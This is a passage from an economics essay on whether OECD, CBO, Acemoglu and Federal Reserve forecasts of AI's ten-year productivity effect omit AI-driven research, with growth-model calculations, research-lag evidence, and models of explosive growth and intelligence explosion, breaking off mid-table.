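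To show the possible scale, Filippucci and colleagues reproduce a scenario from *Machines of mind*, a 2023 essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. Without AI, productivity would grow by 1.5% a year. Through the production channel, AI makes cognitive work 30% more productive, and because such work accounts for 60% of labour, productivity rises by an extra 18% over ten years. AI also makes researchers and innovators more productive, which adds a lasting percentage point to annual growth. By itself, the extra point would take about 17 years to match the 18% gain and would keep raising productivity after that, but a ten-year forecast would end too early to show this.

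The scenario does include a figure for research's effect on growth, which Filippucci and colleagues examine in a footnote. Raising growth from 1.5% to 2.5% would require researchers to become two-thirds more productive, more than double the 30% gain assumed for cognitive work in general. The scenario also assumes that extra research raises productivity one for one, with no delay while firms adopt new inventions. Filippucci and colleagues consider both assumptions fairly optimistic. If researchers became 30% more productive, the same rule would add 0.45 points to growth instead of a full point.

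The footnote leaves out another equally important assumption, that research does not get harder as technology advances. If it does get harder, with β at 3, λ at 1 and TFP growing by 1% a year beforehand, making researchers two-thirds more productive would raise TFP growth to about 1.7% at first, but growth would fall to 1.4% after ten years and drift back towards 1%.

Filippucci and Gal also worked on the OECD's own estimates, which include only savings on existing tasks. The footnote may help explain why. To include research, they would have had to decide how much AI helps researchers and how long inventions take to spread, and they had already found one set of answers too optimistic. They also knew how much the choice could matter, since they attribute Acemoglu's low estimate partly to his more conservative view of AI and innovation.

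A working paper can reasonably leave out an uncertain number, but the total is then the same as if the number were zero. Anyone who quotes the OECD's estimates without reading the 2024 paper will miss its discussion of research.

### What CBO's adjustment for AI contains

CBO's forecast matters more than most because the agency uses it to project the federal budget for ten years and to analyse proposed laws. As Betz explains, the agency estimates potential output from the labour force, the capital stock and TFP. It uses a Solow-type growth model, in which the forecaster has to supply the rate of technological progress. CBO starts with a weighted average of TFP growth over the past 25 years, then adjusts for policies or economic changes that differ significantly from those of that period.

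The average includes the benefits of whatever researchers discovered during those years, so CBO in effect starts by assuming that research will bring about as much benefit as it has recently. The forecast will reflect any speedup in research from AI only if the agency adds an adjustment for it.

CBO does adjust for AI, adding 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives the same figure in *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* (2026). This adds up to about 1% over ten years, which is consistent with Bove's report in Fortune that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would have been without AI (2026, *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4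 million people out of the workforce*).

The agency consistently attributes this gain to businesses using AI. Its January forecast refers to the productivity effects of "the adoption of generative artificial intelligence", and its February summary links faster productivity growth to wider adoption. The February outlook, as quoted in Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*, gives the fullest description. CBO expects the applications "currently in production" to improve business efficiency and the organisation of work, but gradually, because firms take years to fit such technologies into their operations.

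CBO treats faster innovation separately, as an uncertainty. According to Quartz, it thinks AI could speed up the development of new products and new tasks for workers, or could merely keep innovation at the pace of the past two decades. The 25-year average already covers much of AI's contribution if AI only maintains the old pace, but the forecast is too low if AI speeds innovation up.

The 0.1 points therefore almost certainly cover only the production channel. Nothing in CBO's descriptions suggests that it added anything for faster discovery. The phrase "currently in production" also suggests that the estimate is based on the AI tools of late 2025, since CBO finalised its economic projections on 3 December that year.

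The House Budget Committee (2024) commissioned CBO's first report on the economics of AI, a qualitative analysis that appeared in December 2024. CBO put a number on AI's economic effects a little over a year later, and Bove reports that it lists growth from AI among the main uncertainties in its forecast.

CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential growth will average 2.1% a year from 2026 to 2030 and 1.8% from 2031 to 2036, slowing because output per worker grows more slowly. Goldman Sachs forecasts almost the same rate for the late 2020s but expects growth to pick up in the early 2030s, to about half a percentage point a year above CBO's projection. Any discoveries that AI helps to make today would be starting to reach the market in that period. Neither forecaster attributes any part of its figure to AI in research.

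### Why CBO counts human scientists

CBO does have a way to account for research done by people. Betz describes how, in 2024, it estimated two effects of a surge in immigration to the United States on TFP. The new workers were younger and less educated than average, which would hold TFP down over the next five years. But some would work in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and contribute to innovation, which would raise TFP. CBO calls this the innovation effect and expects it to grow slowly over ten years.

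The agency later applied the same reasoning to a loss of immigrant workers. The 2025 reconciliation act, a large tax and spending law, increased funding for immigration enforcement. In a working paper on the methods behind its estimates, CBO (2026) explains that removing workers with less education raises average TFP, while losing people who would have worked in STEM lowers it, because they contribute to innovation. CBO estimates both effects and finds the first larger, so the enforcement measures raise TFP on balance.

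The same law reduced the tax cost of private research and development and raised federal spending on civilian research. CBO estimates that both changes also raise TFP, since published studies suggest that private research benefits the economy by more than the investing firm can collect. Romer described this gap between private and public value.

CBO expects TFP to rise when the country gains scientists or spends more on research. If Congress admitted 10,000 foreign chemists, the agency could account for their effect on innovation, but it has described no such effect for AI that could do the same work.

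The purpose of the forecast explains some of this difference. For the 2025 law, CBO identified how each provision would affect the economy and translated those effects into inputs for its models. Immigration rules and research tax breaks come up in legislation, so the agency needs a way to estimate what a scientist or a dollar of research is worth. It has less need for a similar estimate for AI, because most improvements in AI don't require legislation.

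Another reason is limited evidence. CBO prefers to turn published findings into simple rules. For example, Betz reports that the agency assumes an extra dollar of public infrastructure raises potential GDP by 12.4 cents, based on studies of the US economy. A comparable rule for AI would need an estimate of how much AI raises the output of laboratories, and another of how much TFP grows as a result. The rules for research spending roughly supply the second estimate, but AI's effect on laboratory output is much newer and harder to measure.

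Other American forecasts also rely on current data or existing methods. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from a University of Pennsylvania group that analyses federal policy, combines Acemoglu's task-based framework with an adoption timeline based on earlier technologies such as the web and cloud computing. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the first countries to industrialise pulled far ahead of the rest, but concentrates on data that can be measured today. That approach favours investment and adoption, which statisticians can record within months, over discoveries that may take years to affect output.

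CBO also aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so a large but unlikely gain has little effect on its forecast. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI in laboratories adds one percentage point to annual growth, and otherwise it adds nothing. The average outcome is then 0.2 points higher, twice CBO's whole adjustment for AI, but the middle outcome hardly moves, so a forecaster could accept those odds and still publish the same central forecast.

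These reasons are understandable, but the forecast is still inconsistent. If ten more human scientists would raise TFP, so would software that does the same research. The effect would not have to be dramatic to matter. With λ at 1, β at 3 and TFP growing by 1% a year, a one-off rise of about 12% in the world's effective research would raise TFP by 1% after ten years, roughly the size of CBO's entire adjustment for AI. This calculation leaves out the delay between a discovery and its use, so the rise in research would need to be larger.

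The focus on research spending could also mislead. If AI makes research more productive, a laboratory may discover more on the same budget, but a method that tracks spending will show no change. If the laboratory does the same research for less money, a forecaster who applied the rule mechanically would conclude that innovation had fallen. The rule works well for a tax break, which changes how much firms spend, but badly for a technology that changes how much research the money buys.

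Betz says CBO is looking for better ways to include recent policies and other factors in its baseline TFP forecast. CBO could add AI to the innovation effect without a new kind of growth model by treating AI's contribution as an increase in the effective number of STEM workers. It could publish the result as a separate scenario without changing its central forecast. The difficult part would be deciding how many workers to add.

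### Economists at the Federal Reserve

The paper by Baily and colleagues that uses the light bulb as its example of a temporary boost comes closest to making research central to the question. David Byrne and Paul Soto work at the Federal Reserve Board, which governs the US central bank, and Martin Baily and Aidan Kane work at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. They state that the views in the paper do not represent either organisation, so it does not show what the Federal Reserve expects.

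Besides the light bulb, they consider the electric dynamo and the compound microscope. Early factories used belts to carry power from a steam engine to their machines. Dynamos and electric motors saved energy and let owners rearrange the factory floor, which led to further improvements. Each follow-on invention gives productivity a temporary boost, as the light bulb did, and a long series of them can keep growth higher for much longer.

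Economists call the microscope an invention in the method of invention because it raises growth by making research more efficient. Baily and colleagues looked for signs that generative AI works the same way, by helping researchers observe, analyse, communicate and organise their work. They drew on patents, companies' calls with investors, the topics people ask AI about, and case studies of finance, health care, the information industry and electricity generation.

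Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) found "suggestive evidence" that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. In the July 2025 version, a year before publication, they had called it "substantial evidence". They do not forecast growth in either abstract, and in the earlier version they explain that they chose a qualitative approach because there were only early signs of measurable effects.

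In the introduction to the 2025 version, they write that inventions like the microscope produce a sustained increase in productivity growth. Their abstract is more cautious. It calls the evidence an encouraging sign that AI will raise the level of productivity, with the effect on growth depending on how quickly the economy reaches that higher level. The abstract's wording fits better with the evidence that research gets harder.

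The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas went further in 2025, when it published a chart that included a hypothetical "singularity" path, on which AI overtakes human intelligence and living standards soar. This shows that central bank economists are willing to discuss an extreme outcome in public, but the path is not an estimate of how much more research AI makes possible or how much growth that research produces.

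Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who are Federal Reserve Board staff, examine AI's present effects in a more recent paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They agree with Baily and colleagues that AI appears to have all the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, but they find that most firms use it lightly or not at all and that its effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. They think the recent rise in US productivity growth probably reflects causes that were at work before generative AI spread. Abecasis, looking at the technology sector in particular, attributes more of the rise to AI.

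## The case for leaving research out of a ten-year forecast

Economists can think automated research is important and still leave it out of a ten-year forecast, largely because discoveries take time to affect the economy. A discovery made with AI in 2027 still has to go through testing, approval, investment and adoption before it raises measured productivity, and the forecast period may be over by then. Economists can also argue that there is no agreed estimate of how much AI increases the supply of new ideas, and that ordinary forecasts already allow for a steady flow of them.

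### Acemoglu's reasons

The best-known defence is one sentence in the introduction to *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Acemoglu accepts that AI could have revolutionary effects on science, and gives protein folding and the discovery of new crystal structures as examples. He leaves these effects out because large-scale advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame", and because many current discussions are about automation and about helping workers with their existing tasks. The second reason may explain his choice of topic, but it has no bearing on how large the effect of faster science would be, so his argument depends on the ten-year time frame.

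In his conclusion, he also sets aside the possibility that AI will quickly transform the whole economy. He does not rule it out but sees no evidence of it so far.

Acemoglu explains at greater length why he leaves out new products and new kinds of work. He writes that their gains are hard to measure and that the exposure studies he relies on do not cover them. He also thinks AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, and that larger benefits may require new institutions and regulations. He acknowledges that new products were an important part of how electricity and the internet raised productivity. Many discoveries reach the economy as new products, so even if he had expected AI to speed up science, his method would have missed much of the value.

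Acemoglu has kept to this position as AI has improved. In June 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg 2026) reported that he still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over a decade. He told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubts is near. A month later, in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler 2026), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI models had advanced faster than he expected when he wrote the paper, but that the applications businesses need had developed slowly. He said he would raise his estimate a little, "but not radically".

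In the same interview he said he saw nobody in economics using AI to come up with ideas they could not have had without it. Economists mostly use it to save labour, for example in cleaning data, though he is excited about using AI to turn historical texts into numbers that researchers can analyse. His observation covers only economics, so it is weak evidence about research in general.

He also pointed out that many of today's new drugs predate AI, citing GLP-1 drugs and mRNA technology. This supports his point about timing better than it supports doubts about AI. The drugs patients take in 2026 come from research done years ago, so they are very weak evidence of what laboratories are finding with AI now.

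Acemoglu and Charles Jones, both experts on growth, have reached very different views of AI. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (*AI in Science*, 2026) think this is because Acemoglu studies how machines replace labour in particular tasks, while Jones studies how AI could speed up the production of ideas. Agrawal and his co-authors consider it too early to tell who is right.

### How long research takes to raise productivity

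Some of the best evidence on the delay comes from US government spending. In *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*, Fieldhouse and Mertens studied the research and development (R&D) funding that Congress has granted to five federal agencies since the Second World War. A booming economy can raise both R&D budgets and productivity, so they looked for large, relatively unexpected changes in funding that Congress had not made in response to the state of the economy.

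Business-sector TFP began to rise clearly only about eight years after an increase in funding for non-defence research. It kept rising, and was still higher 15 years after the increase. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* reports that when the government's accumulated stock of R&D grows by 1%, national productivity tends to be about 0.2% higher 8 to 15 years later.

If AI-assisted research took equally long to affect growth, about eight years, only the extra research from the first two years of a ten-year forecast would change the result. This lag is probably the strongest single piece of evidence for leaving research out.

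However, part of the eight-year delay comes from how governments pay for research, and AI need not share that part. Spending rises only gradually after Congress approves the money, according to ITIF's *Govt R&D Appropriations Account for About One-Quarter of Business-Sector TFP Growth* (2023), a commentary from a technology policy think tank. Training researchers also takes time. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that the number of new doctorates in science and engineering rises only seven or eight years after funding does, roughly the time a professor needs to win a grant, recruit a student and see the student through to a degree. A laboratory can start using an AI system without waiting for new researchers to be trained.

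Governments also fund more basic research than companies do, while companies do more of the work of turning ideas into products. AI that helps a company's engineers could therefore raise productivity sooner than AI that helps a university physicist. Fieldhouse and Mertens give a somewhat shorter delay elsewhere, in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, which models the research funding that Congress authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act, a law to support American science and chipmaking. They estimate that if Congress provided all of the money, productivity would rise within a few years and would be 0.2% to 0.4% higher after seven years or more.

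For defence research, however, they found no significant effect on productivity, even after 15 years. They suggest that secrecy is one reason, since other inventors cannot build on classified work. Company secrecy about AI-assisted discoveries could have the same effect.

In medicine, much of the delay can remain even when AI helps. AI could shorten the time it takes to bring a drug to market by 20% to 25%, or about three years, according to *Must AI cure cancer?* in the newsletter Faster, Please. Those figures imply that the process now takes 12 to 15 years and would still take 9 to 12 with AI. A drug whose development began today would reach patients near the end of a ten-year forecast at best. Much of the saving comes from the earliest phase, when researchers look for a promising molecule, and human trials take up much of the remaining time.

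The head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, hopes to cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. Agrawal and colleagues quote him, but they warn that experiments and clinical trials could hold back the overall gain for a long time. AI can also help with trials by choosing better candidates to test. Faster, Please reports that drugs developed with AI have done better in the first two phases of human trials, so the same number of trials could yield more approved drugs, though each one would still need years of testing.

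A company can put a better algorithm into use within days, but for most physical products, someone has to build a factory or replace old equipment first. In the interview with Cowen, Acemoglu used computing as an example of this delay. US productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, but only after about 20 years of investment. Averaged from around 1980 to the 2008 financial crisis, growth was not especially fast. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, with a year or two of rapid growth in an otherwise ordinary decade.

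### No agreed number for AI's effect on ideas

The experiments behind the task-based estimates have flaws, but they produce a number that other economists can check. No equally simple measure exists for research, because a laboratory's output is hard to count and the value of a discovery may take decades to become clear.

Agrawal and colleagues show how much a forecaster would need to know. They divide scientific work into four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing a test, and carrying it out. In their model, a research team's overall productivity is found by multiplying its productivity at each stage, so modest disagreements about AI's effect on the stages become large disagreements about its effect on the team. If AI makes every stage 10% more productive, the team becomes 46% more productive. If it makes every stage 30% more productive, the team becomes almost three times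 as productive.

The next problem is how to translate faster research into growth. Agrawal and colleagues use an equation like Romer's, in which faster research raises growth permanently. In a semi-endogenous model, most of that increase would fade. A forecaster could justify either equation from published work, but the two would give very different results beyond the first few years.

A research term would therefore depend heavily on the forecaster's assumptions. This is a good reason not to put a single figure for it into a headline estimate, but a weaker reason to publish no estimate at all. The institutions face a similar problem with exposure and adoption, and they deal with it by publishing a range. The same is possible for research that Congress pays for. In one analysis, CBO considers what would happen if the government spent $30 billion a year more, or less, on non-defence research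 from 2027 to 2036. CBO also had to choose values for the size of the effect and the delay.

### Whether trend growth already includes AI

A forecaster could also object that adding a research term would count some innovation twice, because a productivity trend such as CBO's 25-year average already includes the benefits of past research. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that government-funded R&D alone accounts for about a quarter of US business productivity growth since the Second World War. Laboratories acquired computers, gene sequencers and online databases during those decades, so the trend also reflects a long series of better research tools. If AI is just the next in that series, extending the trend already counts it.

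This objection is stronger because research input has to grow by 3% a year to sustain TFP growth of 1% when λ is 1 and β is 3. Suppose the input from human researchers grew by only 1% a year, because populations were ageing and fewer people were entering science. By the tenth year, AI would have to raise research input 22% above what people alone could provide to keep TFP growing at 1%. A forecast that assumes this growth will continue already includes that contribution, so adding it would count it twice.

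Forecasters can avoid double counting by defining the research term to include only the research that AI adds beyond what the trend requires. They already have to make this distinction for the production channel. Trend productivity includes decades of savings from spreadsheets, databases and industrial robots, yet the institutions add AI's savings on top because they expect those savings to exceed the usual improvement.

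### A worked example

The following hypothetical calculation illustrates how much a ten-year estimate could miss by leaving research out. As before, λ is 1, β is 3, research input grows by 3% a year, and TFP grows by 1% a year. At the start of the decade, AI multiplies the world's research input by m, and research input then continues to grow by 3% a year from its new level.

When β is 3, each year's research adds to the cube of TFP in proportion to the amount of research done. If TFP starts at 1, ten years of ordinary research add about 0.35 to the cube. TFP therefore ends at the cube root of 1.35, which is 1.105. If AI doubles research input, the addition is 0.70 and TFP ends at the cube root of 1.70, which is 1.193, or 8% higher than it would have been. The general formula, in logarithms, is:

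ten-year TFP growth = (1/3) · ln[1 + m(e^0.3 − 1)]

A delay is easy to include. With a five-year lag, the extra research has no effect on TFP for five years, and after that m times the usual amount of research reaches the economy. The table gives the gain in TFP after ten years, compared with the same economy without AI.

| Research input multiplied by | No lag | Five-year lag | Eight-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
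| 1.1 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 10 | 49% | 31% | 15% |

If AI adds only a tenth to research input, leaving that out changes a ten-year forecast very little. With a lag of five to eight years, the gain is at most 0.05 percentage points a year, far less than the differences between institutions' estimates. Without a lag, the gain is 0.9% over the ten years, which is still small but exceeds Acemoglu's entire estimate of 0.66%.

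Doubling research input at the start of the decade would raise TFP by 8% over ten years. This is more than the OECD's 2024 range of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, which amounts to roughly 2.5% to 6% over the decade, and more than Aghion and Bunel's central estimate of 6.8%. Forecasters who left research out would therefore omit a larger gain than the one they calculated. With an eight-year lag, the gain from research falls to 2%, which is less than the OECD's lowest figure but about three times Acemoglu's total.

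The ten-year gain also depends heavily on λ. With a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.5, which fit the historical record equally well, doubling research input raises TFP by about 4% after ten years instead of 8%. Adding an eight-year lag reduces the gain to less than 1%.

Research input is also unlikely to double overnight. Suppose AI's contribution grows evenly, and research input reaches twice its usual level only at the end of the decade. With the original values of λ and β, the ten-year gain is then about 4% with no lag, 1% with a five-year lag and 0.2% with an eight-year lag. With the longest lag, even doubling the world's research barely changes a ten-year forecast, so Acemoglu could be wrong about how much AI will do for science and still be nearly right about productivity in 2034.

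But the gain in that case continues to grow after the forecast ends. If research input stays at twice its usual level, TFP is about 2% higher after 15 years and 6% higher after 20. Cowen anticipated this problem in a 2024 Marginal Revolution post about Acemoglu's paper. He argued that if many of the benefits of better science arrive in years 10 to 15, the paper is misleading even if its wording is literally correct. His criticism applies more to people who use a ten-year figure to measure what AI is worth than to a budget office, which has to make projections for a fixed period.

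Leaving research out of a ten-year forecast is therefore reasonable if AI contributes little to research, or if its contribution builds up slowly and takes most of the decade to reach the economy, but not if AI greatly increases research early in the period. How large m is likely to be depends on what AI is already doing in laboratories and on which parts of research it cannot speed up.

### An early estimate from computer vision

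Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson had already tried in 2022 to quantify AI's contribution. They estimated how much more heavily research would rely on equipment if scientists everywhere adopted deep learning, but did not measure m directly.

Besiroglu and colleagues collected data on 151 deep-learning models from papers published between 2012 and 2021. Each model was built either to identify what a picture shows or to find the objects in it. For each one, the team estimated how much computing its developers had used to train it and measured how much it improved on the models that other researchers were then using as a standard of comparison.

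They also needed to measure the scientists' contribution, but simple counts of past papers and citations predict the success of new work poorly. They therefore trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the quality of its journal or conference from information about its authors. The network reduced this information to a single number for each team, which they used to measure the team's skill.

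The main statistical analysis could include 136 of the models. Using 1% more computing was associated with progress about 0.15% to 0.18% faster, while 1% more skill among the scientists was associated with progress about 0.28% to 0.30% faster. Scientists still mattered more, but computing mattered far more than equipment does in most research. Across all the estimates, a laboratory making the best use of its budget would spend 29% to 44% of it on computing, whereas equipment accounts for less than 20% in most fields of American science and engineering.

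If all research came to depend on equipment as much as computer vision does, their growth model gives long-run US productivity growth of 2.1% to 2.4% a year, compared with an average of 1.2% from 1948 to 2021. If growth rose to the new rate immediately, productivity after ten years would be about 9% to 13% higher than at the old rate. This is slightly more than the 8% gain from doubling research input in the worked example.

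Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a long-run growth rate, not a path for the next ten years. Before growth could reach that rate, laboratories would have to adopt deep learning and buy the computers, and the authors acknowledge that slow adoption would lengthen the transition. Their result therefore does not refute Acemoglu, who might accept the final growth rate and still expect little of the increase within a decade.

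The result also depends on how quickly research gets harder. Besiroglu and colleagues chose values equivalent to a β of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.4 on the work of scientists. Dividing the exponent by β gives a ratio of 0.8, compared with the 0.32 that other economists have estimated from US growth. Besiroglu and colleagues considered their values consistent with the existing literature, but a ratio closer to 0.32 would make the predicted speedup smaller.

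The estimate holds up fairly well within computer vision. Leaving out random parts of the data changed it little. The growth model would overstate the benefit of more computers if computing were a poor substitute for scientists, but a test on the data supported the ease of substitution that the model assumes. The two tasks give quite different answers, though. Image classification alone implies long-run growth of 1.6% to 1.8% a year, while object detection, based on only 40 models, implies 3.1% to 3.9%.

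It is much less certain that other sciences would behave like computer vision, where researchers have millions of labelled images and a clear score for success. In many fields each data point requires an expensive experiment, so extra computing may help less. The sample also leaves out papers that gave too little detail about their computing, so it may over-represent projects that used a lot of it and used it well.

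All of the models predate the release of ChatGPT, and the estimate does not cover AI systems that do parts of the research themselves.

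## The case that automated research is the decisive omission

The worked example multiplied research input by m once, then kept it growing at its old pace no matter how much technology improved. Economists who see automated research as the decisive omission reject this assumption. If AI systems do the research, the idea loop should keep raising m as technology improves.

The institutions leave out the feedback loop, so they rule out acceleration through research before looking at any data. In the CBO and Acemoglu models, one discovery never makes the next come sooner, however capable AI becomes. Growth may well not accelerate, but that depends on parameters such as λ and β, which these forecasts omit.

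### Machines in the idea production function

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models what happens when machines take over research. It treats research as Acemoglu treats production, as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do, such as sequencing genomes, exploring chemical reactions, ordering supplies and solving equations.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one research task can stand in for another. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks and then stops. If σ is below one, the tasks left to people soon limit the pace of research again, and AI has only a level effect as long as β is above zero. If σ equals one, the long-run growth rate rises, because the economy can keep adding machines. If σ is above one, research can proceed without people, and investment in machines is enough to make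 growth accelerate. Aghion and his co-authors regard a σ below one as the natural case.

AI could go beyond half the tasks and take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. A fixed number of researchers could then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so effective research would keep growing without population growth, and technology would improve at a steady rate. This requires the supply of research machines to grow fast enough, which it does, for example, when β is below one. With β at 3 and a constant population, machines would become the scarce input and growth would still fade.

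### Two conditions for acceleration

The conditions are simplest when machines do all the research. Take AI software, with a fixed number of computer chips to run it on. A is now the quality of the software, and R is the research that goes into improving it. If software that is twice as good lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers, R is proportional to A. The idea production function then becomes:

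growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, each doubling of software quality speeds up progress by 41%. With β at 1.5, each doubling slows it by 29%. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They express it as a ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, which must be above one for progress to accelerate.

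In the economy as a whole, machines might do all the research while production still needs people. Suppose a fixed share of output pays for the research machines. A 1% rise in TFP raises output by 1% straight away. Firms invest part of the extra output, and once the capital stock has caught up, output is higher by 1/(1 − α) per cent, where α is capital's share of income. With α at a third, that is 1.5%. Research input also rises by 1.5%, but the better technology makes further progress about 3% harder when β is 3. Growth accelerates only if:

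λ / (1 − α) > β

With λ at 1, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 3, so growth does not accelerate.

The loop still adds to growth. An extra 1% of technology funds 1.5% more research, which eventually adds another 0.5% to technology. That 0.5% funds research that adds another 0.25%, and so on, so the total gain approaches 2%. Long-run TFP growth is therefore twice what it would be with human researchers alone.

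However, population growth still drives the process. If population grows by 1% a year, long-run TFP growth rises from a third of a per cent to two-thirds. That is still below the 1% the worked example assumed for the present, when research input is growing faster than population. If population stopped growing, TFP growth would fall towards zero with or without the machines.

Aghion and colleagues reach the same condition in a more general form that also covers partial automation. When σ and λ both equal 1, the share of research tasks that machines do replaces λ, so growth can accelerate even if people still do some of the research. In their illustration, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and the left side of the condition is twice what acceleration requires. But they assume a β of 0.5. With a β of 3, the same automation would provide only a third of what acceleration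 requires.

The β of 3 comes from research by people and may be too high for machines. Research gets harder partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. An AI that could absorb far more of what is already known might avoid this problem. Research also gets harder because people find the easiest discoveries first. Aghion and his co-authors compare this to fishing, where AI might help the fishermen but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond".

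They also describe how AI could slow growth. Suppose each invention needs a machine to do one step and then a person to do the next. If AI makes new inventions replace old ones almost immediately, people have little time to profit from their work, so they stop doing their part of the research.

### Chips, software and everything else

The economy-wide condition treats all technology alike, but β is about 3 for the whole economy and about 0.2 for computer chips. Automated researchers run on chips and software, which have improved much faster than most technologies, so the same spending buys more automated research each year. The economy-wide condition leaves this out.

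*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, where advances in one can speed up progress in the others. In the technological feedback loop, better chips can run more AI researchers, who can write better software, which can help to design the next chips. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research and more chips.

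*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), a slide presentation of an early version of the project, opened with the quoted claim that automating AI research was enough. In the finished paper, the answer depends on whether the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A simplified version with four kinds of work shows how to add the loops together. Call the total amount of work that AI systems can do "AI labour". It rises in proportion to the quality of software, the quality of chips and the amount the economy spends on chips. AI does a share s of the tasks in software research, h in chip research, a in all other research and p in production. If AI labour rises by 1%, then in the long run:

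- software improves by s × r(software) per cent;
- chips improve by h × r(chips) per cent;
- other research raises TFP by a × r(other) per cent, which raises output by 1/(1 − α) times as much;
- AI's own work in production raises output by p per cent.

Each of these increases AI labour again. If together they add more than the original 1%, growth accelerates. The condition is:

s × r(software) + h × r(chips) + a × r(other)/(1 − α) + p > 1

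Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper, that the calibration needs only labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector and the share of tasks that AI does. They take their estimates of the returns from Bloom and colleagues and from a study of progress in language models.

Reasonable values are about 1 for software, 5 for chips (λ at 1 and β at 0.2) and a third for other research. With α at a third, the four shares then have weights of 1, 5, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 7.5. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, growth accelerates once that share exceeds 1/7.5, or about 13%. Davidson and colleagues report the same threshold and also find that automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth.

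The 13% covers tasks AI can do instead of people, in whatever quantity the economy can afford. Acemoglu's estimate that 20% of US work is exposed to AI also includes tasks that AI only helps people to do faster.

The threshold also depends on setting σ to one, so that the remaining human tasks never become weak links. Davidson and his co-authors consider this unrealistic, but they show that growth can still accelerate with weak links if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

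Chips account for two-thirds of the total weight, so the threshold depends heavily on the history of Moore's law. If the returns to chip research were 1 instead of 5, AI would have to do about 29% of tasks everywhere. Chips are also the slowest part of the technological loop. Chan and colleagues point out that a laboratory can use better software almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

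### A singularity within six years

In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, which leads to a singularity within six years. The simplified condition shows why growth accelerates in this case.

| Kind of work | Weight | Share AI does | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
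| Other research | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Production | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.325 |

Software research contributes exactly 1, so alone it would keep progress steady but not speed it up. The 5% automation elsewhere takes the total past the threshold, mostly through chips. If the returns to software research were 0.5 instead of 1, the total would be 0.825 and there would never be a singularity. With 5% automation elsewhere, a singularity requires returns to software research of at least about 0.68.

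The date also depends on how fast AI is improving at the start, and Davidson and colleagues calibrate the simulation to recent trends. Since 2012, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. A loop that starts at this speed can repeat many times in six years. If software improved only as fast as the average technology, the same loop would take far longer.

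A singularity here means that output becomes infinite at a definite date, so the six years are best read as the time growth would take to reach a limit that the model leaves out. Davidson and his co-authors call the calculation illustrative and warn that a singularity could take many decades if the loops are only just strong enough to produce one.

They use "explosive" for any growth whose rate keeps rising in this way. The threshold of 30% a year comes from a report that one of them wrote five years earlier. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) examines whether the world economy could grow ten times as fast as its average of about 3% a year since 1900.

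### Estimates of the returns to software research

Software research is the one sector in the simulation that AI fully automates, so its returns, r, matter most. Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research input has grown. If both have grown steadily, r is the ratio of the two growth rates.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives one of the newest estimates of r. The work an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms, the two rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio, r, is 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

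Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers language models and computer vision. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also gives a figure for computer vision. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied computer chess.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
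|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
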